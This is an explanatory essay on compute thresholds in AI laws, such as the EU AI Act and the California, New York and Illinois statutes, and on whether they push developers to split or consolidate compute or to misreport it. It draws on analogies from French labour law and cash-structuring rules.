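# Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation and the Incentive to Consolidate or Split Compute

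## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty, limit or ban applies. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and South Korea have included such thresholds in their rules for artificial intelligence, mostly to single out the few models that might do large-scale harm. Most thresholds measure the arithmetic used to train one model. Others measure the speed of a chip or a group of connected chips, and some measure all the computing one developer uses. A developer can often rearrange its hardware or projects more easily than it can do without them, so a threshold may give it a reason to consolidate or split whatever the threshold measures.

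### Training, chips and clusters

The models these laws address are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. For a language model, the developer first cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error, called the loss. The software then calculates a small change to each parameter that would have improved the prediction, applies those changes, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. This long first stage is pre-training. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning on narrower data and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Inference is the computing the finished model does to answer the people who use it.

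Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and it runs on chips that can do many of these operations at once, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers network thousands of them into a cluster, where they work on the same task and exchange results during training.

"Compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of calculation it performs, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. The amount of calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The article compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.9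 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week.

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model before buying an hour of chip time. The usual rule of thumb, which Kaplan and colleagues used in their 2020 work on scaling laws, is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. When the model guesses a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working out the corrections costs roughly twice as much again, which adds four.

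Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the 10^26 that American laws use. The estimate is rough and covers only pre-training. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N has to be the number of active parameters.

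The same example shows why the difference between work and speed matters in law. An H100, NVIDIA's successor to the A100, is rated at about 990 trillion FLOP/s. Assuming for illustration that the chips sustain 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 105 days on 10,000 H100s and about half as long on 20,000. A threshold on training compute treats the two runs the same, while a threshold on cluster speed could cover only the run on the larger cluster.

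### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators use compute thresholds mainly because training compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, but this relationship is much less smooth. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps result from how the tests are scored, since a test that accepts only exact answers hides partial progress. Regulators may not need to settle this dispute. If nobody can list in advance what the next model will be able to do, a compute threshold at least directs their attention to the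 models most likely to have unexpected abilities.

A developer can also give a figure for compute before training starts, because large runs are expensive and planned in detail. Dangerous capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Two of the American state laws make direct use of this early figure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power a person "has used, or intends to use", and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a model above its threshold.

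Outsiders can check training compute, at least in principle. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage over capability tests, which may need access to the model itself, but they also note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. Chip-hours alone also don't show whether two jobs trained one model or two, and a threshold on a model's training compute depends on that.

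Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. These figures exclude staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore leaves out universities and most start-ups without an explicit exemption. This holds only for a while, since the number of operations a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

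Heim and Koessler see another advantage in compute, which they consider hard to game. With a given architecture and training method, a developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, and so gives up some of the capability that worried the regulator. This argument holds for a developer that actually uses less compute, but not for one that uses the same amount and arranges it so that less of it counts towards any single unit.

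### A filter, and what can slip through it

Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" because three loose correlations connect the two: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Harm also depends heavily on factors outside the model, including who wants to misuse it and how well society can cope.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter, identifying cheaply and with legal certainty the models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. A few precautions may apply as soon as a model reaches the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses user counts in this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates,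 but reaching that number does not mean the platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler also think most AI rules should not depend on compute, since problems such as bias in a hiring tool can occur at any size.

They also conclude from this that a cruder measure should trigger lighter and more reversible duties, and that stricter duties should require a higher threshold. Existing law only partly follows this principle. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, but the EU imposes heavier duties.

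If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the result is some paperwork and an evaluation. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because that model never reaches the second stage, where someone might have noticed the danger. Specialised models are the clearest example of dangerous models that a threshold can miss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours once its users had it search for toxicity. The paper adds that scientific models may need so little training compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

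A newer objection also applies to general models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that capability increasingly comes from what happens after training, when a model can sample many answers, reason at greater length or use software tools. In his hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. If the real effect is anywhere near that large, a threshold on training compute will miss models it was meant to catch. Ansari would still keep thresholds as a pre-screen and add separate rules on inference, which puts him closer to Heim and Koessler than his criticism suggests. They differ mainly on how many dangerous models the threshold misses, which nobody has measured.

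### The instruments

The table gives the main instruments that use a threshold on training compute, with their status in October 2026.

| Instrument | Unit and number | What crossing the threshold brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One model's training, more than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Applies since August 2, 2025 |
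| US Executive Order 14110 | One model's training, more than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notify the government, report on the security of the model's parameters, share safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | One model's training, more than 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 1, 2026 |
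| New York RAISE Act | One model's training, more than 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents; published safety framework for large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | One model's training, more than 10^26 operations | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and yearly independent audits of large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
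| South Korea's AI Basic Act | One system's training; a decree sets the number (10^26 FLOP in the 2025 draft) | Assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate bill) | One system's training, more than 10^26 operations | Federal evaluation before release | Introduced September 2025 |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model falls under the law's heavier rules. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), those rules are aimed at the most advanced models of the day and any others with equivalent impact, and the threshold is an initial way to identify them. A model can therefore fall under the heavier rules without reaching the threshold. Guidelines from July 2025 add a lower threshold for identifying general-purpose models.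 According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. This threshold is indicative, so a model below it may still count and one above it may not.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first federal threshold in the United States, 10^26, in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California used the same number in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out the law's definition, which New York and Illinois later adopted almost word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE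 Act)* (2026) reports that New York's original bill also required that the computing for a model cost more than $100 million, and that the final version dropped this condition to match California. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

The three state laws use the threshold mainly as a filter. A developer that crosses 10^26 operations must publish information and report incidents, and the more demanding duties apply only if it also has large revenues. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks the main duties faces a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that computing for the training run costs, though publicity and audits may matter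 more to a company than the fine.

Some proposals use compute thresholds as more than an initial filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would have required registration and benchmark tests for models with less compute, and a government permit before training for models with more. Other proposals would ban training any model above a compute ceiling, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational research consortium. Under a ceiling, no later evaluation can correct a mistaken judgment based on compute, so the argument for compute as an easy first screen doesn't apply, and developers have far more to gain from staying just below the threshold.

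### Four things to count

Every threshold in the table applies to the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Executive Order 14110 also had a threshold for computing clusters, based on how many operations a cluster could perform per second, regardless of how it was used. American export controls apply to chips and depend mainly on their speed. A rule can also apply to a developer, adding up all the computing that the company and its affiliates use across every model and site.

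Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips in four clusters at separate sites and is training three models. It has three units under a rule on training, four under a rule on clusters, 100,000 under a rule on chips, and one under a rule on developers. The company can change the first two counts without buying or giving up any chips.

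## Why the unit of count changes behaviour

Whether that company would bother to rearrange its chips depends on what it would save and what the work would cost. The argument that a threshold causes fragmentation, the division of compute into more and smaller units, has four premises:

1. The duties above the threshold are costly.
2. The developer can divide the unit for less than those duties cost.
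3. The rule counts the parts separately.
4. Expected sanctions do not cancel the gain.

All four have to hold. Nobody will rebuild a data centre to avoid filling in a form, and a developer gains nothing from dividing a unit if the regulator adds the parts together again. Where the rule does count the parts separately, the other premises come down to one comparison. Splitting pays if

D > w × C + p × S

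where D is the cost of the duties, C the cost of the computing, w the share of extra computing that splitting requires, p the chance of a penalty and S its size.

A limit on the number of units gives developers the opposite incentive, to consolidate. Suppose a law allows a company three data centres without limiting their size. A small data centre counts the same as a huge one, so the company does best to make each as large as it can. This argument assumes that the developer wants more capacity than three ordinary sites can hold, that it can enlarge a site for less than the extra capacity is worth, and that the law attaches no duty or penalty to size.

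### Size, number, total and speed

A rule can limit the size of each unit, the number of units, their total size, or their speed. Suppose a company's chips have the combined capacity of 96,000 H100s (96,000 H100-equivalents). The rules in the table are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Arrangement it favours | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on any cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Ten clusters of 9,600 | Fragmentation |
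| At most three sites | Three sites of 32,000 | Consolidation |
| Duty on any developer with more than 50,000 in total | None, since the total stays at 96,000 | Neither |
| No training run may use more than 9,600 at a time | Longer runs | Time replaces size |

The company keeps every chip under either rule. It avoids the duty on clusters by splitting its chips, while the limit on sites leads it to build clusters more than three times as large as the ones the duty was meant to cover. A law that allowed only three sites and also capped each at 10,000 H100-equivalents would be far stricter than either rule alone, because the company could keep at most 30,000.

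The duty on the total is the same however the company arranges its clusters. But what counts as one company matters, since two subsidiaries with 48,000 each would both fall below 50,000 if the rule counted them separately.

A limit on speed restricts how much computation a developer can do per second, but not for how long. At 40 percent of their rated speed, all 96,000 chips would finish a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, in 11 days. With 9,600 chips, the same run takes about 110 days and produces the same model. If the developer keeps those 9,600 chips running, it passes the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP about ten months after starting. A limit on cluster size has the same weakness, because a cluster's size in H100-equivalents is a measure of its speed. The delay may still help a regulator who wants to inspect a run before it finishes.

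### How much splitting has to save

The second premise is the easiest to quantify, though these figures are only illustrative. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and sustains 40 percent of its rated speed, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP then takes 14 million chip-hours and costs about $28 million, and a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $280 million.

Suppose a rule imposes duties on large clusters, and training the same model on several small clusters wastes 10 percent. Splitting then costs $2.8 million for the smaller run and $28 million for the larger one. Leaving penalties aside, a developer saves money by splitting only if the duties cost more than that. The real loss depends on the training method and the links between sites, and the developer would also have one-off costs for engineering and buildings.

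*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a paper on how firms might respond to the EU AI Act, cites two estimates of what the duties cost. One puts the cost of bringing some systems into compliance at up to €400,000, which is far too little to justify splitting even the smaller run. The other puts the added cost at up to 17 percent of development costs. At that rate, splitting would save money on both runs, since it wastes only 10 percent of the computing. Neither estimate is specific to the largest models, so the first premise is still weakly supported for the laws now in force.

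The American state laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. Complying is unlikely to cost $28 million, so on these numbers a developer would have little reason to split a run of 2 × 10^26. A permit requirement that delays training for months, or a ban, could give it more reason to split. Under a ban, D is the whole value of the model to its developer, so even a very wasteful way of splitting might be worthwhile.

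A firm has to weigh penalties only if splitting breaks a rule. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves money. One of their older examples is a 2001 Chrysler car whose wheel spacing let it count as a light truck, a category with less burdensome environmental requirements. Fines are a poor remedy for avoision because they give a firm a strong reason to respect the wording of a law but no extra reason to respect its purpose. This applies even to the AI Act's heaviest fines, which reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision under the Act so far, which they attribute to the Act being new. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) also warns that developers may game compute thresholds instead of addressing risks, although Cohere develops models itself and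 has an interest in the debate.

### Notches and bunching

Economists call a jump in cost at a threshold a "notch". A firm just above a notch is worse off than one just below it, so some firms that would otherwise end up slightly above it stay below. Researchers then find more firms than expected just under the threshold and fewer just over it, a pattern called bunching. The size of the bunching indicates how much firms will give up to avoid the duties.

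*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) is a well-known study of a notch in French labour law. A firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, adopt a profit-sharing plan and send the government monthly reports on its labour contracts, among other duties. The paper studies the effect of this threshold using tax records covering French firms from 1995 to 2007. Its main estimates use manufacturing firms in 2000.

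Firm sizes usually follow a power law, which looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France the line breaks at 50 employees. The graph shows a bulge at 49 and just below, a valley up to about 58, and then a lower line parallel to the first. In a model fitted to this data, better managers run larger firms, and each manager decides whether growing past 49 employees is worth the duties. In the model, the bulge and the valley come from firms that stop short, and the lower line comes from firms that accept the duties and hire fewer people because of them.

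They estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The jump in cost at the threshold was only about a fifth of one average worker's yearly wage, because an estimated saving in fixed costs offset most of the tax on the first 50 workers. Even so, 12 percent of firms with 49 employees still had 49 a year later, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 employees that still had 47. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

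The researchers also checked whether firms were splitting, since a company with 50 workers could become two companies with 25 each. Splitting has drawbacks, because each company must keep its own accounts and show that it operates independently, and the owner loses some control. The break at 50 appeared among stand-alone firms as well as subsidiaries, so splitting can't explain all of it. But the break was less marked when the researchers counted subsidiaries together as groups, which could mean some groups had divided themselves to stay below 50.

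Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, dispute what the bulge means. The number of employees in a French tax return is self-reported by the employer. When they recalculated it from social security records, which list each employee, the peak at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer workers than the records showed rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent near the threshold. A false figure had almost no downside for the employer, because it generally did not affect tax, and under-reporting seems to have helped firms avoid setting up a works council. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent at a declared size of 50, but did not jump at 50 in the recalculated figures.

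Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and seen a weaker break. They argued that their estimate still held because it depends mainly on the lower line above 50 and much less on the peak at 49. The 3.4 percent figure looks doubtful after this criticism, since it relies on the assumption that firms obey the law and report honestly. Both studies nevertheless found that employers reacted strongly to the threshold of 50. They differ on how many of those employers changed their firms and how many changed only their paperwork.

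Regulators would face the same uncertainty with compute. A developer near a threshold might train a smaller model, which may be what the regulator wanted, but it might also split a larger run or declare too low a figure. Bunching in the declared figures would look the same in all three cases, and there may be too few models to detect it. The French study had about 200,000 manufacturing firms. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) recommends using a compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

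*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that a rule may fail if each company decides for itself whether it is covered, and cites an earlier New York AI policy where this caused trouble. Independently checking how much training compute a developer has used may require monitoring the hardware it uses.

### Splitting cash

Cash reporting is a closer parallel to fragmentation, because a person can avoid a report by dividing a sum without giving up any of it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) says the Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, defines structuring as breaking up transactions to evade reporting and record-keeping requirements, and gives the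 example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days.

There is statistical evidence that people do this with cryptocurrency. In *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, Nershi (2024) studied an anti-money-laundering rule that requires exchanges to check customers whose transactions reach 1,000 dollars or euros. Nershi collected transactions from more than 60 exchanges and used bunching estimation, which compares the number of transactions just below a threshold with the number that a smooth distribution would predict. Nershi found significant signs that customers adjusted their transactions to avoid the checks. This is good evidence for the general mechanism, but it provides little evidence about the second premise for AI, because dividing a payment is far easier than dividing a training run.

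Banks can often spot structuring easily. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) describes screening software that tracks the amount and frequency of deposits at a bank's different branches. The software catches structuring so readily that people in the industry consider the resulting reports something of a nuisance.

According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a cloud company can fairly easily detect a training run that a customer has spread over the company's own data centres. If the customer splits the run among several cloud companies, each sees only its own part.

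### Developers already want to use less compute

Dean Ball doubts that compute is a sensible thing to count. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, which he published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in spring 2024, he compares compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. Such a law gives banks a reason to stay small, but their wish to grow counteracts it. Compute, by contrast, is a cost, so AI developers try to use less of it even when no law applies. A threshold gives them another reason to do so, and Ball expects capable models to fall below any fixed number as methods improve.

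This is a strong argument against leaving a threshold unchanged for years, but it is less relevant to splitting. A more efficient training method lowers a developer's costs, while dividing a run usually raises them, so developers will adopt efficient methods under any law but need a further reason to split. Ball also accepts that the developers of the most advanced models aim for massive scale, and such a developer may well spend its savings on a larger run.

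Ball points out that the largest developers have access to so many data centres that they are looking for ways to train one model across several of them. This makes fragmentation more likely. If they develop these methods for ordinary business reasons, they will already have paid for much of the engineering, so splitting a run to avoid a duty will cost them little extra. An outsider would also find it difficult to tell why they had split it.

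### How a rule can reduce the incentive

The most direct way to weaken the first premise is to make duties gradual. *The California Report* notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp boundary. Several small steps are better than one large one because a developer that splits a cluster in two might escape only the highest step, although splitting it into ten might still escape them all. The incentive to split disappears only if the burden is proportional to size, since two halves then bear as much as the whole. A fee per operation would be proportional, but model evaluations are harder to scale down, and a permit is either required or not.

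French law softened its threshold by basing it on firm size over time. Askenazy and colleagues explain that for most of the period from 2002 to 2015, a firm had to set up a works council only if it had reached 50 employees in at least 12 months of the previous three years, and it then had a year to comply. A rule like this helps firms whose size fluctuates around the threshold, since one busy season doesn't trigger the duty, but a firm determined to avoid the duty still has the same reason to stay below 50.

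An aggregation rule deals with the third premise by counting related parts as one unit. According to Klasing Associates' *Structured Cash Deposits and Criminal Tax Exposure Under Federal Law*, a law firm's guide, American banks must add up the cash transactions they know one person made in the same business day. For the EU's threshold, Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to a model's parameter updates, with specific exceptions, so that a developer could not lower its total by dividing the work into stages.

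Every aggregation rule leaves something out. FinCEN notes that banks need not add up cash deposits made on different days for the currency report. A rule that adds up all of a model's training compute still leaves out inference. Ansari points out that none of the existing compute thresholds imposes duties on inference, so a developer can shift work there without adding to the count.

Adding parts together also requires information that perhaps no single party has. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that cloud companies could securely exchange data on training runs, but warns that this raises commercial secrecy and antitrust problems. Regulators could instead lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but *The Closing Window* (2026) says this would make tracking compute harder and more intrusive.

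Anti-avoidance clauses cover some of the cases that aggregation misses because they apply based on why an activity was divided. Under the American regulation quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring*, a person can be guilty of structuring without exceeding $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. Structuring is a felony that can carry a prison sentence, so the clause also weakens the fourth premise. A compute rule could likewise treat several clusters or training runs as one if the developer had divided them to escape a duty. That purpose would be difficult to prove where developers routinely train across several data centres, since they would have an ordinary explanation for the division.

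The regulator can also have the power to designate models below the threshold. *The California Report* describes how the EU regulator may consider a model's number of parameters, training data, energy use, test results and market reach, for which 10,000 registered business users is one indicator. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to risky models that the numerical thresholds miss. A developer then can't be sure that splitting its compute will let it escape the duties, so it has less to gain from splitting. But this power reduces the legal certainty that made compute attractive to regulators, and it only helps if someone notices a model that its developer had no duty to report.

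## Counting the operations used to train a model

A rule for adding up training compute has to specify which operations count toward a model and which firm must count them. Developers train most models in several stages, often on text generated by other models, and many start from another firm's model. If the legal definition omits one of these steps, developers have a reason to shift compute into it.

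### What the laws count

Article 51 of the EU AI Act counts the "cumulative amount of computation used" to train a model. The Act's recitals are explanatory passages that guide courts without binding them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* includes all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. Both passages count computation by model, regardless of which firm did the computing.

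The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add practical tests, including one for firms that modify someone else's model. The guidelines aren't binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so most firms will probably treat them as binding.

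California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier model. It doesn't mention synthetic data. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a clause on distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The clause would have treated a student of a frontier model as a frontier model too if its compute cost more than $5 million. The final law uses California's wording instead, so the clause is most useful as an example of how a rule can cover a model based on the capability it gains from another model.

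Two older American texts show why the wording about later training matters. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have argued that a model trained in two halves, each below 10^26 operations, never reached the threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, did count fine-tuning, but apparently only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. On that reading, a firm could have started with a model trained on 10^25 operations and kept fine-tuning it without the added operations counting toward the threshold.

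### Counting by default

A more systematic definition comes from Erben and colleagues, who wrote their 2025 report for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. It is an external study and doesn't state the Commission's position. Their rule counts by default whatever contributes directly to parameter updates in the final deployed model. For a doubtful technique, the developer asks two questions:

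1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

If either answer is yes, the computation counts.

The second question matters because generating training data can take far more computation than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while updating the network on that move took only about 10^11. A rule that counted only the updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the operations. Erben and colleagues count the search as well, because the positions it produced were valuable mainly to the version of the program being trained at the time. Language models raise the same issue, since in reinforcement learning a model writes many answers and learns from the scores they receive.

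Their other worked case, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B, comes out differently. In one stage of training, the model learned to prefer the better of two answers to the same prompt. Other developers could reuse the prompts, answers and ratings, so the computing used to produce them doesn't count. The trainers also needed the probabilities that an earlier version of the model assigned to each answer. Other developers have no use for those, so the computing used to produce them does count. The countable work in this stage came to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the original training, which is too little to noticeably change the total under any accounting rule. Yet the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

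Erben and colleagues also let developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. They chose 20 percent because it is slightly more than the error they expect in the measurements. For a model far above or below the threshold, this saves paperwork without changing which side of the threshold the reported total falls on. Near the threshold, it can change the result. A developer that spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 2 × 10^24 on later stages has used 1.1 × 10^25, but the later stages are only 18 percent of that, so it might leave them out and report a figure below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with a true total of almost 1.25 × 10^25 could be reported as below the threshold in this way. A regulator could prevent this and still save developers most of the paperwork by excusing them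 from keeping detailed records of the small items but requiring them to include a rough estimate of those items in the total.

### Two estimates of the same run

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, usually 20 to 60 percent for language models. The parameter method estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. It is rough but fairly accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more.

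Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures, and regulators to compare the threshold with their geometric mean, the square root of their product. (Their annex refers to the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower.) Suppose a developer declares 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. But the developer's hardware records list 10,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40 percent utilisation, which gives about 2.1 × 10^25. The geometric mean is about 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and the regulator can also ask about the discrepancy. The chips may have done other jobs during those 60 days, or the developer may have left out a training stage.

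The comparison catches large omissions better than small ones. In 23 cases where both figures were available, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues give a tenfold difference as an example of an implausible gap. A developer that used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore declare half of that in one estimate without raising suspicion. Even if its other estimate were honest, the geometric mean of the two would be about 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The developer also supplies both figures, so it could falsify them consistently. Utilisation is easy to misstate because values within its normal range can change the total threefold. A regulator needs outside evidence to test the figures against, such as electricity use, test scores that are too good for the declared compute, reports from employees, or checks by cloud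 providers.

Exclusions in the legal definition further weaken the comparison. The hardware method counts every operation the chips performed, so it gives a useful upper bound, but it can't separate the operations the definition includes from those it excludes. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding particular techniques, though their own rule departs from this advice by excluding synthetic data that other developers could reuse.

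The number format also complicates the count. A chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the hardware estimate has to use the peak speed for the format the developer trained in. Erben and colleagues would count operations equally whatever their precision. But for an experimental kind of model with one-bit parameters, they suggest replacing the 6 in the formula with about 0.16, because its operations use about a thirty-eighth of the energy. That adjustment measures energy rather than operations, and it would give developers an odd reason to prefer one-bit training if the technique ever worked for frontier models.

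### A base model from another firm

When one firm trains a model in successive stages, the EU and California both add together the operations from each stage, so the firm can't lower its count by calling the second stage a new project. Counting is harder when a firm further trains another firm's model.

Technology's Legal Edge reports that a firm that modifies a model may become the provider of a separate model if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is judged case by case, but the Commission will generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the new provider's documentation, data summary and copyright policy need to cover only what it added. But a firm that becomes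 a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

An earlier draft used a fixed figure. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, anyone who used more than a third of 10^22 FLOP to modify a model would have been presumed to be a provider. This would have covered a great many firms. Erben and colleagues guess that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a hundred times the draft figure but only about 1 percent of the model's pre-training. Under the relative test, such work does not make a firm a provider. A Commission spokesperson explained the reasoning in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, saying that many European businesses only adapt existing models and that a small change should not subject them to the full set of obligations.

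If a firm trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^24 for further training, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold, so the firm has to notify the Commission.

Now suppose a different firm does the further training. The first firm's model used only 9 × 10^24 operations, so no presumption of systemic risk applies to it. The second firm used exactly a third of that, and the test requires more than a third, so the Commission would not presume that the second firm is a provider. The finished model is the same as before, but neither firm has clearly crossed a threshold. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, in which case the wording of Article 51 favours adding the two firms' computation together, because it refers to the computation used for the model's training and not to who paid for it. Erben and colleagues take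 the same view and would require notification once the original training plus the enhancement seems reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

Whether the second firm counts as a provider can also depend on what it knows about the original model's compute. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines set fallback figures for a modifier that can't be expected to know or estimate that compute. For a model without systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the fallback as a third of 10^23 FLOP. The second firm's 3 × 10^24 is about ninety times that, so the buyer becomes a provider if the seller keeps its compute secret but not if the seller discloses it. This gives a buyer near the threshold a useful reason to ask for the number, but it also means that the same training brings different duties depending on the answer.

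The American state laws have a similar gap at ten times the scale. If one firm trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 3 × 10^25, California's wording includes the original training run, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the finished model is a frontier model. But New York defines a frontier developer by the compute a person has used or intends to use, and neither firm used 10^26 operations itself. On a literal reading, a frontier model could therefore exist without a frontier developer.

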